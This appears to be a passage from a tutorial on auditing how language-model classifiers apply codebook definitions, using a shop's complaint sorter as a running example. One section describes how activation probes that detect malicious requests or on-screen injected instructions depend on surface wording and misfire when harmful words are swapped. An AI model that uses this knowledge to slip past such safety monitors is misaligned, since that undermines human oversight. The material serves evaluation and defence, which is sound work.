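- **Definition:** The writer describes a state of affairs that breaches a favourable expectation about an order or the shop's service.
- **Clarification:** Tone doesn't matter. Polite and sarcastic mails count if they report a breach.
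- **Negative clarification:** An insult with no reason attached is OTHER. So is a question about an order, unless the writer mentions something that should have happened by now.
- **Positive example:** "Great, another week without my parcel." The writer expected the parcel and is being sarcastic.
- **Negative example:** "I can't complain about the delivery." The writer is satisfied.

The mail most easily confused with this category is an ordinary question about an order, which belongs under "other". "Where is my parcel?" could come from someone who ordered an hour ago or has waited three weeks. The negative clarification is there so that the reader goes by what the mail mentions and does not guess.

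The shop then adds a rule for each boundary case it has come across:

| Mail | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "The parcel came on Thursday, not on Tuesday as promised. No problem for me." | complaint | A broken promise counts even if the customer dismisses it. |
| "If it isn't here by Friday, I'll want my money back." | other | A warning doesn't count until the problem has occurred. |
| "The lamp arrived broken, but the replacement is perfect. Thanks!" | other | A problem that the shop has already solved doesn't count. |

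The rules about warnings and solved problems follow a distinction that political scientists make when they code news reports. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activist's hunger strike. Under the paper's codebook, announcing the strike is a threat, holding it is a protest, and ending it after negotiations is yielding. All three reports contain the words "hunger strike", so a model that labels by those words alone will get at least two of them wrong.

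The shop could reasonably have chosen other rules. It will probably want to include the Thursday mail if it uses the label to decide who gets an apology, but it may not if it is looking for customers who are owed money. Definitions of well-established categories also vary. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares how four widely used codebooks define a protest. One requires at least three participants and excludes labour strikes, online protests and events with violent protesters. Another has no minimum size and includes online and violent protests. A report about angry youths smashing shop windows therefore has different correct labels under different codebooks, and none of the codebooks is more accurate than the others.

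### Is the codebook complete?

When a definition is vague, human annotators ask whether strikes count or how many people make a protest, and the researcher has to decide. A language model usually just returns a label, which Halterman and Keith call a silent failure. They suggest testing whether a codebook is complete enough by having two experts apply it separately, with nothing else to go on. The experts should agree almost perfectly. The shop could give the same hundred mails to two employees and look at each disagreement. The codebook needs another rule if both employees applied the existing rules properly and still disagree, but not if one of them misread the mail or overlooked a rule.

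A better model won't make up for a missing rule. Halterman and Keith simulated a study of how peaceful protests affect an outcome such as voting. In the simulation, peaceful protests had a small positive effect and violent events had a strong negative one. When the codebook didn't mention violence, the estimate was wrong however accurate the simulated model was. A statistical correction based on 1,000 expert labels didn't help, because the experts had followed the same incomplete codebook. Similarly, if the shop's codebook doesn't cover dismissed delays, its answer key will have the same gap, and comparing the sorter with the key won't reveal it.

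Detailed entries do improve labels. He and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 15 categories of political action. Average macro F1 was 0.457 when the prompt contained only the category names, 0.574 with short definitions added, and 0.633 with examples and boundary rules added too. For the much easier choice between cooperation and conflict, it rose only from 0.893 to 0.914, so boundary rules seem to matter most when categories are similar. An earlier system scored 0.824 on the 15 categories. It tested hand-written statements about each category and used a fixed decision tree to resolve difficult cases. Developers can therefore also build boundary rules into the program instead of relying on the model to apply them.

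### Why a correct label is weak evidence

When the shop's prompt contains the label "complaint", a definition and perhaps some labelled examples, these normally lead to the same answer. A correct label therefore doesn't show which of them the model used. The model could have ignored the definition and relied on what "complaint" usually means.

Halterman and Keith found signs that Mistral-7B, a small open model, did not always apply the codebook definitions it was given. It labelled one news report "rally", a word in the report's first sentence, although the report clearly matched the codebook's definition of a demonstration. It labelled a call for more education funding as support for welfare, although the welfare entry explicitly excluded education. In one comparison, it scored higher when given only the label names, without the definitions.

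Accuracy can also barely change while many individual labels do. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in their most detailed codebook, 21.2% of the labels on a set of 312 texts changed, but average accuracy only went from 0.619 to 0.625. Someone who applied the definitions would have given the same labels in either order.

### Reassigning the definitions

To find out whether a model relies on label names or definitions, an auditor has to make the two point to different answers. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, do this by moving each definition to a different label. Suppose the shop had three labels, "complaint", "question" and "praise". The auditor puts the complaint definition under "question", the question definition under "praise", and the praise definition under "complaint", without rewording them. "My parcel never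 arrived" should now get the label "question". If the model answers "complaint", it has kept the original mapping, and if it answers "praise", it has followed neither the original mapping nor the new one.

Mishra and colleagues ran this audit on three datasets with existing human labels: news reports of US protests (CCC), reports of political violence in Pakistan (BFRS), and sentences from party manifestos. They used ten rearrangements and 1,000 texts per dataset. The table gives the average percentage of Mistral-7B's answers in each group.

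| Dataset | Number of labels | New definition | Original mapping | Another label | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 8 | 10.75 | 55.80 | 32.35 | 1.10 |
| BFRS | 12 | 12.87 | 20.93 | 65.34 | 0.86 |
| Manifestos | 49 | 3.24 | 30.25 | 57.94 | 8.57 |

A model that picked labels at random would match the new definition 12.5% of the time with 8 labels, 8.3% with 12 and 2.0% with 49. Mistral-7B's results are close to that on all three datasets, so it barely followed the new definitions. It didn't consistently follow the old ones either. On BFRS, about two thirds of its answers matched neither set of definitions, which suggests that most of its errors there didn't come from relying on the familiar label names.

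Part of the confusion may come from the prompts. The BFRS entries refer to each other by name (the "riot" entry classifies a clash between students and police as a "violent political demonstration"), and Mishra and colleagues left the text of the entries unchanged, so the rearranged codebook probably contradicted itself in places. In their own version of the test, He and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. Their scores against the reassigned labels were between 0.064 and 0.191. They also note that they didn't give human coders the altered codebooks. People might do better, but they would probably also make mistakes if "praise" meant "question". Anyone who repeats the audit should replace every mention of the old names in the instructions, entries and examples.

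Mishra and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the audit tests whether a model accepts a new pairing of names and definitions, not whether it can learn a new category boundary. The shop is more likely to need the second ability, because it may well change how it labels dismissed delays but is unlikely ever to rename complaints "questions".

### What fine-tuning and retrieved examples do

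If the prompt isn't enough, a developer might fine-tune the model. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each dataset and repeated the audit. In all six cases, the fine-tuned models were more accurate under the normal codebook, but they also gave the original label more often under the rearranged codebooks, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Agreement with the new definitions fell for both models on CCC, rose by 2 points for Llama on the manifestos, and showed no clear change in the other three cases.

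The account of training in the previous section would predict this result. Every training example paired the same names with the same definitions, so a model could reduce its loss without using the definitions. If the shop fine-tunes its sorter on last year's mail and then changes the rule on dismissed delays, editing the codebook in the prompt may have little effect.

Retrieving examples can also raise accuracy. For each new text, a program finds the most similar texts in a labelled collection and adds them to the prompt with their labels. With 8 to 20 such examples alongside the codebook, Mistral-7B's F1 (averaged over the classes, weighted by how common each is) rose from 0.404 to 0.551 on the manifestos and from 0.548 to 0.774 on BFRS. On CCC it rose only from 0.658 to 0.677.

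Most of the large gains didn't require a language model. Mishra and colleagues also took the same retrieved examples and chose the most common label among them. This vote achieved 75% of the improvement on the manifestos and 93% on BFRS. The examples helped mainly because similar texts tend to have the same label, so the gains are not evidence that the model applied the definitions any better.

Retrieved examples can even make a model less likely to apply a new definition if their labels still follow the old one. Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of two labels in each dataset, first leaving the labels on the examples as they were and then changing them to match. Mistral-7B's F1 under the swapped definitions was 0.221 on CCC with the old example labels and 0.567 with the matching ones. On BFRS, the figures were 0.370 and 0.739. So if the shop changes a rule, it also has to relabel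 the stored examples that the rule affects.

### The model's prior idea of the category

Relying on a familiar label name does little harm if its familiar meaning matches the codebook. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested whether this match predicts accuracy, using toxicity, which datasets define very differently. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of the message "you are awful at this", which may be toxic in an online game but isn't hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group.

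Their measure, definition-specific familiarity, needs no labelled texts. They ask the model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic. Six separate embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, then measure how similar this explanation is to the dataset's definition. The score is the average of the six results.

Casanova and colleagues calculated this score for nine models on six datasets, 54 pairs in all, and compared it with accuracy when the prompt contained only the name of the task. Because some datasets are harder than others, they used a partial correlation, which removes the average differences between datasets. The correlation was +0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.62. Three measures of whether a model had memorised the texts showed no positive correlation after the same adjustment.

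A correlation of 0.41 is useful for choosing between models but too weak to replace a test on labelled mail. It also doesn't show that familiarity makes a model more accurate, and Casanova and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational. The calculation removes differences between datasets but not between models, so a generally better model might both explain toxicity well and label it well.

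### Rescue and corruption

If a model's prior idea of a category differs from the codebook's definition, the obvious remedy is a better prompt. Casanova and colleagues test whether this works by comparing each model's answers before and after changing the prompt. They measure the rescue rate, which is the share of originally wrong labels that become correct, and the corruption rate, which is the share of originally correct labels that become wrong.

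In the earlier count for the shop, the sorter labelled 940 of 1,000 mails correctly and 60 incorrectly. Suppose that a longer prompt corrects 24 of the 60 errors but introduces 47 new ones:

- rescue rate = 24 / 60 = 40%
- corruption rate = 47 / 940 = 5%
- new accuracy = (940 + 24 − 47) / 1,000 = 91.7%

The prompt has made the sorter worse, although 40% sounds much better than 5%. In general, if *a* is the original accuracy, *r* the rescue rate and *c* the corruption rate, accuracy changes by

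(1 − a) × r − a × c

With an original accuracy of 94% and a rescue rate of 40%, the longer prompt helps only if the corruption rate is below about 2.6%. This limit is lower for sorters that are already more accurate.

Casanova and colleagues tested nine models on five toxicity datasets. They report that adding instructions or examples corrected 34.8% of the errors the models made when the prompt only named the task. This figure counts each error once per prompt tried, so the share of errors that at least one prompt corrected could be higher. Adding the correct definition alone raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%.

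The models' most confident errors were the hardest to correct. Casanova and colleagues asked each model for a label and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The rescue rate was 51.8% for errors with an initial confidence between 60 and 70, and 20.8% for those above 90. Repeated attempts didn't help much. When the researchers gave the models examples, then the definition, and then an explicit request to reconsider, the rescue rate reached 18.7% after the third step, and only 8.5% for high-confidence errors.

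The models that were easiest to correct were also easy to mislead. With a definition of hate speech borrowed from another dataset, Mistral-Small-24B had a rescue rate of 73.7% and a corruption rate of 21.0%. Its accuracy without a definition averaged 78.0% across the datasets, and at that accuracy the two effects almost cancel out.

### Confidence under a wrong definition

Casanova and colleagues tested whether a mistake in a codebook like the shop's would show up as low confidence. They gave models six definitions that didn't belong to the dataset, some narrower than the correct one and some broader. The definitions clearly affected the models' labels. With the narrower definitions, which required an attack on a protected group, the models marked too few texts, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and with the broader ones they marked up to 13 points too many.

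Their average confidence changed little. It was 87.0 with no definition, 88.1 with the correct one, and between 85.0 and 90.6 with the others. With a broad definition of toxicity in games, accuracy fell to 76.4%, but average confidence was 88.5.

Casanova and colleagues call this a calibration failure, although they also note that a model has no particular basis for detecting that a definition is wrong for the job. High confidence could be reasonable for a model that applies the wrong definition competently. Either way, it doesn't show whether the shop's codebook describes the mails the shop wants to find. A much better check is to compare the model's labels with labels from a person who knows what the sorter is for. The shop could also try several reasonable wordings of the definition, as Casanova and colleagues recommend, and see how many labels change.

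### Do models put the definition first?

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, appear to contradict the audit. They tested four models with every possible assignment of definitions to labels and concluded that models generally prioritize an explicit definition over what they learned in training. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for random ones. The table gives the score with the correct definitions, followed by the average for all the wrong assignments.

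| Model | Natural language inference | Mental health | Hate speech | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.35 → 0.17 | 0.42 → 0.27 | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| LLaMA-3 (8B) | 0.42 → 0.34 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.13 → 0.09 |
| Phi-3 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.20 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.03 |

The meaning of these drops depends on whether the answer key changed along with the definitions. If it did, GPT-4's score of 0.74 would mean that it followed the new definitions almost as well as the normal ones. But Mohammadi and colleagues treat the drop itself as evidence that models rely on definitions, which only makes sense if the key kept the original labels. In that case, with three equally common labels, a model that followed every definition perfectly would score −0.2 on average. Three of the five wrong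 assignments swap two labels, which gives a score of 0, and the other two move all three, which gives −0.5. GPT-4's 0.74 would then mean that it mostly ignored the new definitions, just as Mistral-7B did in the audit by Mishra and colleagues.

So the disagreement may be largely about interpretation. The conclusion is also less firm than it first sounds, since the paper's abstract describes the use of definitions as "neither guaranteed nor consistent". But the larger drops on mental health and hate speech suggest that definitions have some influence, and three possible explanations for the variation are worth checking.

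**Model size** doesn't explain much. In a smaller run of the audit by Mishra and colleagues, with 200 texts per dataset and one rearrangement, Llama-3.3-70B followed the new definitions 24.5% of the time on both CCC and BFRS, compared with 16.5% and 6.0% for Mistral-7B. But it also kept the original mapping more often, and on the manifestos it never followed the new one. Rescue rates don't rise steadily with size either. Casanova and colleagues measured 44.2% for a 24-billion-parameter model and 27.8% for a 72-billion-parameter one. None of these studies included the strongest current models, which may behave differently.

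**The task** seems to matter more. For natural language inference, all four models in the study by Mohammadi and colleagues did better with no definition than with a correct expert-written one (0.86 against 0.80 for GPT-4). For hate speech, all four did better with the definition. Models may need less help with a task that is common in their training data. But models rarely followed reassigned definitions on the political datasets, which are also specialised, so the subject can't be the whole explanation.

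**The type of conflict** probably explains the most. A reassigned definition contradicts the label's name, but a narrower definition of toxicity still fits the name, and the models Casanova and colleagues tested adjusted to it. Removing the familiar names also helps. When He and colleagues replaced them with "LABEL_1", "LABEL_2" and so on, the F1 for their detailed codebook was 0.519, compared with 0.081 when they swapped the names. The models could evidently use the definitions when the names didn't contradict them.

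Unlike the other models, GPT-4 also declined to answer when Mohammadi and colleagues gave it openly contradictory definitions for natural language inference. For the shop, a refusal would be more useful than a plausible label, because someone would notice the problem.

The shop's most likely change is a new exception to an existing rule, which is another type of conflict. Halterman and Keith tested this type by adding a note to a codebook entry saying that the category does not apply if the text discusses an elephant, and adding a sentence about elephants to the texts. They ran the original and altered codebooks with the original and altered texts, in all four combinations. The model should reject the category only when both the note and the elephant are present, and it passes only if it gets all four combinations right. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did poorly.

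The shop can run a similar test by reversing its rule on dismissed delays, so that the Thursday mail becomes "other", and running the same mails through the sorter again. The labels should change on mails where a customer dismisses a delay and on no others.

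## Finding out which cues a classifier uses

If the sorter doesn't apply the shop's codebook, the shop will want to know which cues it uses instead. The easiest test is to hide the part of each mail that decides the label and measure how often the sorter still gets the label right. This shows whether the label can be predicted from the rest of the mail, but not whether the sorter relies on the rest when it has the whole mail. Removing a suspected cue, or making it contradict the text, shows more about the sorter itself. The strongest evidence comes from editing the cue out while keeping the meaning, and measuring how much the label's probability changes.

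### Hiding the decisive part

In a partial-input test, a classifier gets only a part of the text that shouldn't be enough to determine the label. Gururangan and colleagues ran this kind of test by hiding the premises. The shop could hide the body of each email and leave only the subject line and order number.

In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 in this way. The models had to label 250 published cancer trials as positive or negative, depending on whether each trial had met its primary endpoint, the main outcome it set out to measure. They received the title and abstract, only the title, or only the DOI, a string of characters that identifies a publication. For two further conditions, Windisch reversed the result reported in the abstract, which also reversed the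 correct label. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| Title only | 82 | 88 | 79 |
| DOI only | 67 | 63 | 63 |
| Title and abstract, result reversed | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| The same, with the original DOI | 99 | 97 | 95 |

The good results with titles alone are not very surprising, since some titles state the outcome. A DOI doesn't, and the 63% accuracy that Gemini and Claude reached with DOIs isn't clearly better than always answering "positive", which would have been right for 58.4% of the trials. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 57% to 69%, which includes that baseline.

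A model that learned nothing from the DOI would label positive and negative trials "positive" equally often. Claude gave that label to 63% of the positive trials and 37% of the negative ones. For Gemini the figures were 55% and 25%, and for GPT-5.2 they were 76% and 45%. Gaps of 26 to 31 points are very unlikely to arise by chance with 250 trials, so all three models got some information from the DOI.

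The models may have memorized the trials from their training data. But a DOI can also reflect the publisher, journal and year, and some journals may publish more positive trials than others. Windisch suggests swapping DOIs between trials, or inventing new ones that match the originals on publisher and year. If the models are still accurate with invented DOIs, memory of the particular trials can't explain their accuracy.

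Even then, the models might not use the DOI when they also have an abstract. A poor result wouldn't rule out reliance on the cue either, as with the missing premises in MultiNLI.

### Removing a suspected cue

The auditor can also delete only the suspected words from each text and see how much worse the classifier does. Several researchers have tested probes for malicious intent this way. The probes read a language model's activations and score how likely a request is to be harmful.

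Such studies usually report AUROC (often just AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. An easier way to calculate the area is to pair every text from the positive class with every text from the other class and find the share of pairs in which the one from the positive class has the higher score, counting a tie as half. Suppose a classifier that detects complaints gives two complaints scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and gives three other emails 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The complaint has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

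An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and random scores give about 0.5. Below 0.5, the ranking is reversed. At 0.10, a harmless request outranks a malicious one 90% of the time, so reversing the scores would give a fairly good classifier with an AUROC of 0.90.

If both classes have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, AUROC also shows how far apart they are. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives the formula

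AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where *d* is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of the spread, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.5 gives *d* = 0, while 0.10 gives *d* = −1.8. So a value of 0.10 means that the average malicious request scores well below the average harmless one.

*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper from ICML 2026, reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. If the removal had only left the probes with no useful information, the AUROC should have fallen to about 0.5. Something must have made the probes usually score malicious requests lower than harmless ones.

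Removing words from only one class could do that. Suppose a probe's score is the number of alarming words in a request. Every malicious request contains at least three, 90% of harmless requests contain one or two, and the other 10% contain none, so the AUROC is 1.0. Deleting the alarming words from only the malicious requests gives them all a score of 0. They then tie with 10% of the harmless requests and score below the rest. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC falls to 0.05. If the words are deleted from both classes, every request scores 0 and the AUROC is 0.5.

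The deletions could also have left gaps only in the malicious requests. A probe trained on complete sentences might give broken ones low scores, and would then be separating damaged text from intact text. In both cases the fall below 0.5 would come from how the words were deleted, and the probe may have no tendency to rank ordinary malicious requests low. An auditor could check by deleting the same words from both classes and, in a separate test, deleting an equal number of unremarkable words from the malicious requests.

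A more basic weakness of cue removal is that the cue may be part of the meaning. "How do I make a bomb?" without "bomb" is no longer a malicious request, so even a perfect classifier should change its answer. The drop from 1.0 suggests that the probes depended on those words, but some of that dependence may be legitimate.

### Replacing the harmful content

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by replacing the harmful content with something harmless and keeping the grammar. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread", so the correct label for the edited request is "harmless". They trained probes on three language models, each time using a set of malicious requests and a set of ordinary instructions. The probes labelled at least 98.6% of the original malicious requests correctly.

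The probes still marked 63% to 92% of the edited requests as malicious, an accuracy of 8% to 37%. GPT-4o then rephrased edited requests from two of the datasets while keeping them harmless, and accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. The requests' phrasing must therefore have caused many of the errors.

These probes also made the opposite error, missing malicious requests. When Wang and colleagues trained them on one malicious dataset and tested them on two others, the probes recognised between 0% and 43% of the malicious requests. A simple classifier that only counted words and short word sequences had done nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, with most accuracies above 95%, so the probes needed to learn little more than wording to do well on them.

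The probes behind these results and those in *The Illusion of Intent* were trained on different data and probably learned different cues, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. In one case, malicious requests dropped to the bottom of the ranking when they lost their key words. In the other, most requests stayed on the malicious side even though "bomb" had become "bread". Cues found in one probe therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

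Tsatsos provides some evidence in favour of probes. He trained them on a dataset in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words, and tested them on types of request absent from the training data. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that used only the text's words or characters. On requests from another source, the probes' advantage shrank, with scores of 0.669 to 0.840 against 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default cut-off, the probes marked 29% to 42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding requests from that source as unsafe. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem with harmless requests that contain sensitive biological terms.

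Comparing a probe with a text classifier puts a limit on how much of the probe's accuracy simple word statistics can explain. But the probe's higher accuracy could also come from surface patterns too complicated for word counts to capture, so it doesn't prove that the probe relies on meaning.

Near-perfect scores don't rule out shortcuts. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a probe achieved an AUROC of 0.998 at detecting malicious instructions placed visibly on an AI agent's screen. Later comparisons with similar-looking but harmless overlays suggested that the probe could have been detecting added text of any kind. This explanation is tentative because the test used only 20 of the agent's runs and the comparisons weren't planned in advance.

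### Putting cue and content in conflict

In a conflict test, the cue suggests one label and the text clearly supports another. The shop could take a thank-you email and attach the address of a customer who complains every month. If the label changes to "complaint", the sorter used the address.

Windisch created such conflicts by reversing the reported results of the cancer trials. This meant editing the results and conclusions in all 250 abstracts, but the titles of only 13. The models labelled 96% to 99% of the edited abstracts correctly, so they weren't just recalling the published outcomes. GPT-5.2 and Gemini did slightly better on the edited abstracts than on the originals, perhaps because the edited results were more explicit.

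Adding the original DOI did not visibly change GPT-5.2's accuracy and lowered Gemini's and Claude's by one percentage point, which is only two or three trials. Most of the loss came from trials that had originally failed and now appeared to succeed, where Gemini's accuracy fell from 96% to 92% and Claude's from 92% to 90%.

Windisch interprets this as occasional competition between the identifier and the text. The direction of the effect fits that interpretation, but the models ran with default settings and no fixed seed, so a second run on the same inputs could label a few trials differently even without such competition. The main finding is that all three models nearly always followed the abstract. They might do worse when the evidence is less explicit than a sentence stating whether the trial met its endpoint.

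A conflict test also misses any influence too weak to change the label. If the customer's address raises the probability of "complaint" from 0.05 to 0.40, the label stays "other". Windisch didn't compare probabilities because the commercial services didn't all provide comparable figures. The shop could measure the probabilities if it ran a model on its own machines.

### From possible cues to a shortlist

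All of these tests start with a suspicion about a particular cue. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for cues as well as the testing. They applied their multi-stage system mainly to the inference dataset MultiNLI (MNLI).

First, GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that have nothing to do with the task. It has to write each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A rule for the shop might be

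`"still" in mail.lower().split()`

which is true if "still" is one of the words in the mail. Because the rule is a program, anyone can run it on the whole dataset and get the same result each time. It can also differ from its description. The rule above doesn't match "still," with a comma, since splitting at spaces leaves the comma attached to the word. UNMASK therefore has a second language model, Qwen3-32B, check each rule against examples, and GPT-4o rewrites the ones that don't work. From 5,000 MNLI examples, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates.

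The next stage measures how strongly each rule is linked to each label. Suppose the word "still" occurs as follows in 1,000 of the shop's mails (the counts are invented):

| | Complaint | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contains "still"** | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| **Doesn't contain it** | 70 | 810 | 880 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The odds that a mail is a complaint are 30 to 90, or 0.33, if it contains "still", and 70 to 810, or 0.086, if it doesn't. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second:

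(30 / 90) / (70 / 810) = 3.9

A ratio of 1 would mean no link. A ratio of 3.9 is a fairly strong link, yet three quarters of the mails with "still" are not complaints. The ratio also doesn't show how common the word is. If only 3 complaints and 9 other mails contained "still", and the row below stayed the same, the ratio would again be 3.9.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a link this strong would arise by luck. It keeps the totals in the table fixed and assumes that the word and the label are unrelated. The probability that exactly *k* complaints contain "still" is then

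P(k) = C(100, k) × C(900, 120 − k) / C(1000, 120)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. About 12 complaints should contain the word by chance. Adding up P(k) from 30 upwards gives far less than one in 100,000.

With 172 rules and three labels, UNMASK runs 516 such tests, and about 26 would pass at the 5% level even if no rule were linked to any label. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results below 5%. They also split the examples 70/30 and accepted a link only if it was significant, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, in the larger part and again in the smaller one.

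One further filter removed rules that matched more than 90% of the texts with a label, because these might be part of the label's definition. Another removed rules for which fewer than 35% of the matching texts had the label. The ten highest-ranked cues went on to the next stage. Up to this point, UNMASK had examined only the data, so the list would have been the same for any model trained on it.

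### Screening and verified edits

UNMASK then runs a conflict test on a trained model, using existing texts where the cue is present but its usual label is wrong. For the shop, these are the 90 mails that contain "still" but aren't complaints, such as "The lamp still looks lovely". If the sorter marks 18 of them as complaints (20%), but only 22 of the 810 mails that contain neither a complaint nor "still" (2.7%), it may be relying on "still".

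Mails with "still" may also tend to mention dates and delays, and the sorter may be reacting to those. Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, and all ten MNLI cues passed the screening for both, so the screening alone couldn't show any difference between the two models.

In the decisive stage, GPT-4o therefore rewrites a text so that the rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. For the shop, it might turn "I'm still waiting for the parcel you promised for Monday" into "The parcel you promised for Monday hasn't arrived". The program runs the rule again to check that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label by labelling the new text without being told the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

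For each accepted edit, UNMASK calculates

Δp = p(usual label | edited text) − p(usual label | original text)

If the sorter gave "complaint" a probability of 0.92 before the edit and 0.71 after it, Δp is −0.21, a drop of 21 percentage points. UNMASK counts a cue as used if the average drop exceeds 3 points and is statistically significant at the 1% level.

The table shows the results for the ten MNLI cues, with three training runs of each model. "Frequency" is the share of texts with the cue's usual label that contain the cue. The changes in probability are evidently BERT's, since RoBERTa's were below 3 points for the three cues that only BERT used.

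| Cue | Usual label | Odds ratio | Frequency | Change (points) | Shown to be used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 | both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.18 | 38.7% | −13.2 | both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | 26.2% | −11.4 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | −11.1 | both |
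| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in just one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4% | −8.6 | both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0% | −6.7 | BERT |
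| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in just one | contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 | neither |

BERT used nine of the cues and RoBERTa six. A cue's odds ratio in the data did not reliably predict its effect on the model. The three word-overlap cues had odds ratios of only 3.1 to 3.5, but removing them had the largest effects. These cues are common, so a model can reduce its training loss on many examples by learning them. The cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, occurs in just 1% of the contradictions, so learning it would reduce the loss very little.

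The models may well use that last cue a little, even though it was classed as "used by neither". Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, which is more than for two of the cues that BERT did use. The result wasn't significant (p = 0.11 in one BERT run), but Ravuru and Srivastava had only 27 pairs of original and edited texts for this cue. They calculate that a test of this size would detect such an effect only about a third of the time. A good chance of detecting it would have required roughly 120 pairs.

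### Why a strong link doesn't prove reliance

The results for film reviews show even more clearly that a cue can be linked to a label without the classifier relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK on two sentiment datasets, IMDB and SST-2. The ten cues selected for each were mostly lists of words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful", with average odds ratios of 5.14 on IMDB and 4.94 on SST-2. Eight of the IMDB cues and five of the SST-2 cues appeared in enough texts to be tested. BERT relied on none of the cues tested, and the average change in probability was −0.67 points on IMDB and −0.26 on SST-2.

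From the odds ratios alone, one would have expected BERT to depend on these words more than on shared words in MNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava see the result as correct, because words like "superb" are how people express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect.

BERT may still use words like "superb" as cues. The edited review has to remain positive, and IMDB reviews average over 200 words, so plenty of other praise may remain. The result shows that BERT doesn't need these words to reach its answer when the text is positive anyway. They might still change its answer for a short or mixed review. This explanation is less convincing for SST-2, where the sentences are much shorter, but the sentiment tests used only one model and one training run.

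GPT-4o's rewriting might itself confuse a model, lowering the probability whether or not the model used the cue. This evidently didn't happen with the film reviews, where the changes in probability were small, but it could still happen with MNLI, where the edits have to change more than a few adjectives. The shop could measure this effect by making edits of a similar size that leave "still" in place and comparing the two drops.

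### What the edits can miss

Even a verified edit can change more than the cue. In a human audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label, but only 45 of the 50 edits to inference texts did. Some of the other five had weakened the statement, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". A model should be less confident that a weaker statement contradicts the premise, so part of the drop in probability could be justified. Similarly, a hypothesis that shares few words with its premise may be harder for anyone to judge.

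An edit can also leave some of the cue in place. In an example from Ravuru and Srivastava about temples in Nepal, the original hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may be pagodas because "no one knows" the style. In the edited version, the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The rule for negation lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the program counts the negation as removed. A model that relies on negation in general could still use "cannot", and the measured drop would then be too small.

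Cues often occur together, and UNMASK normally removes them together. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the resulting drop is therefore an upper limit on what each cue in the edit contributes. When they removed cues together from online comments labelled for toxicity, BERT and RoBERTa appeared to use all ten cues, which included mentions of race and religion, insults, and interjections. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed only the interjections, the drop for BERT was no longer significant (p = 0.068).

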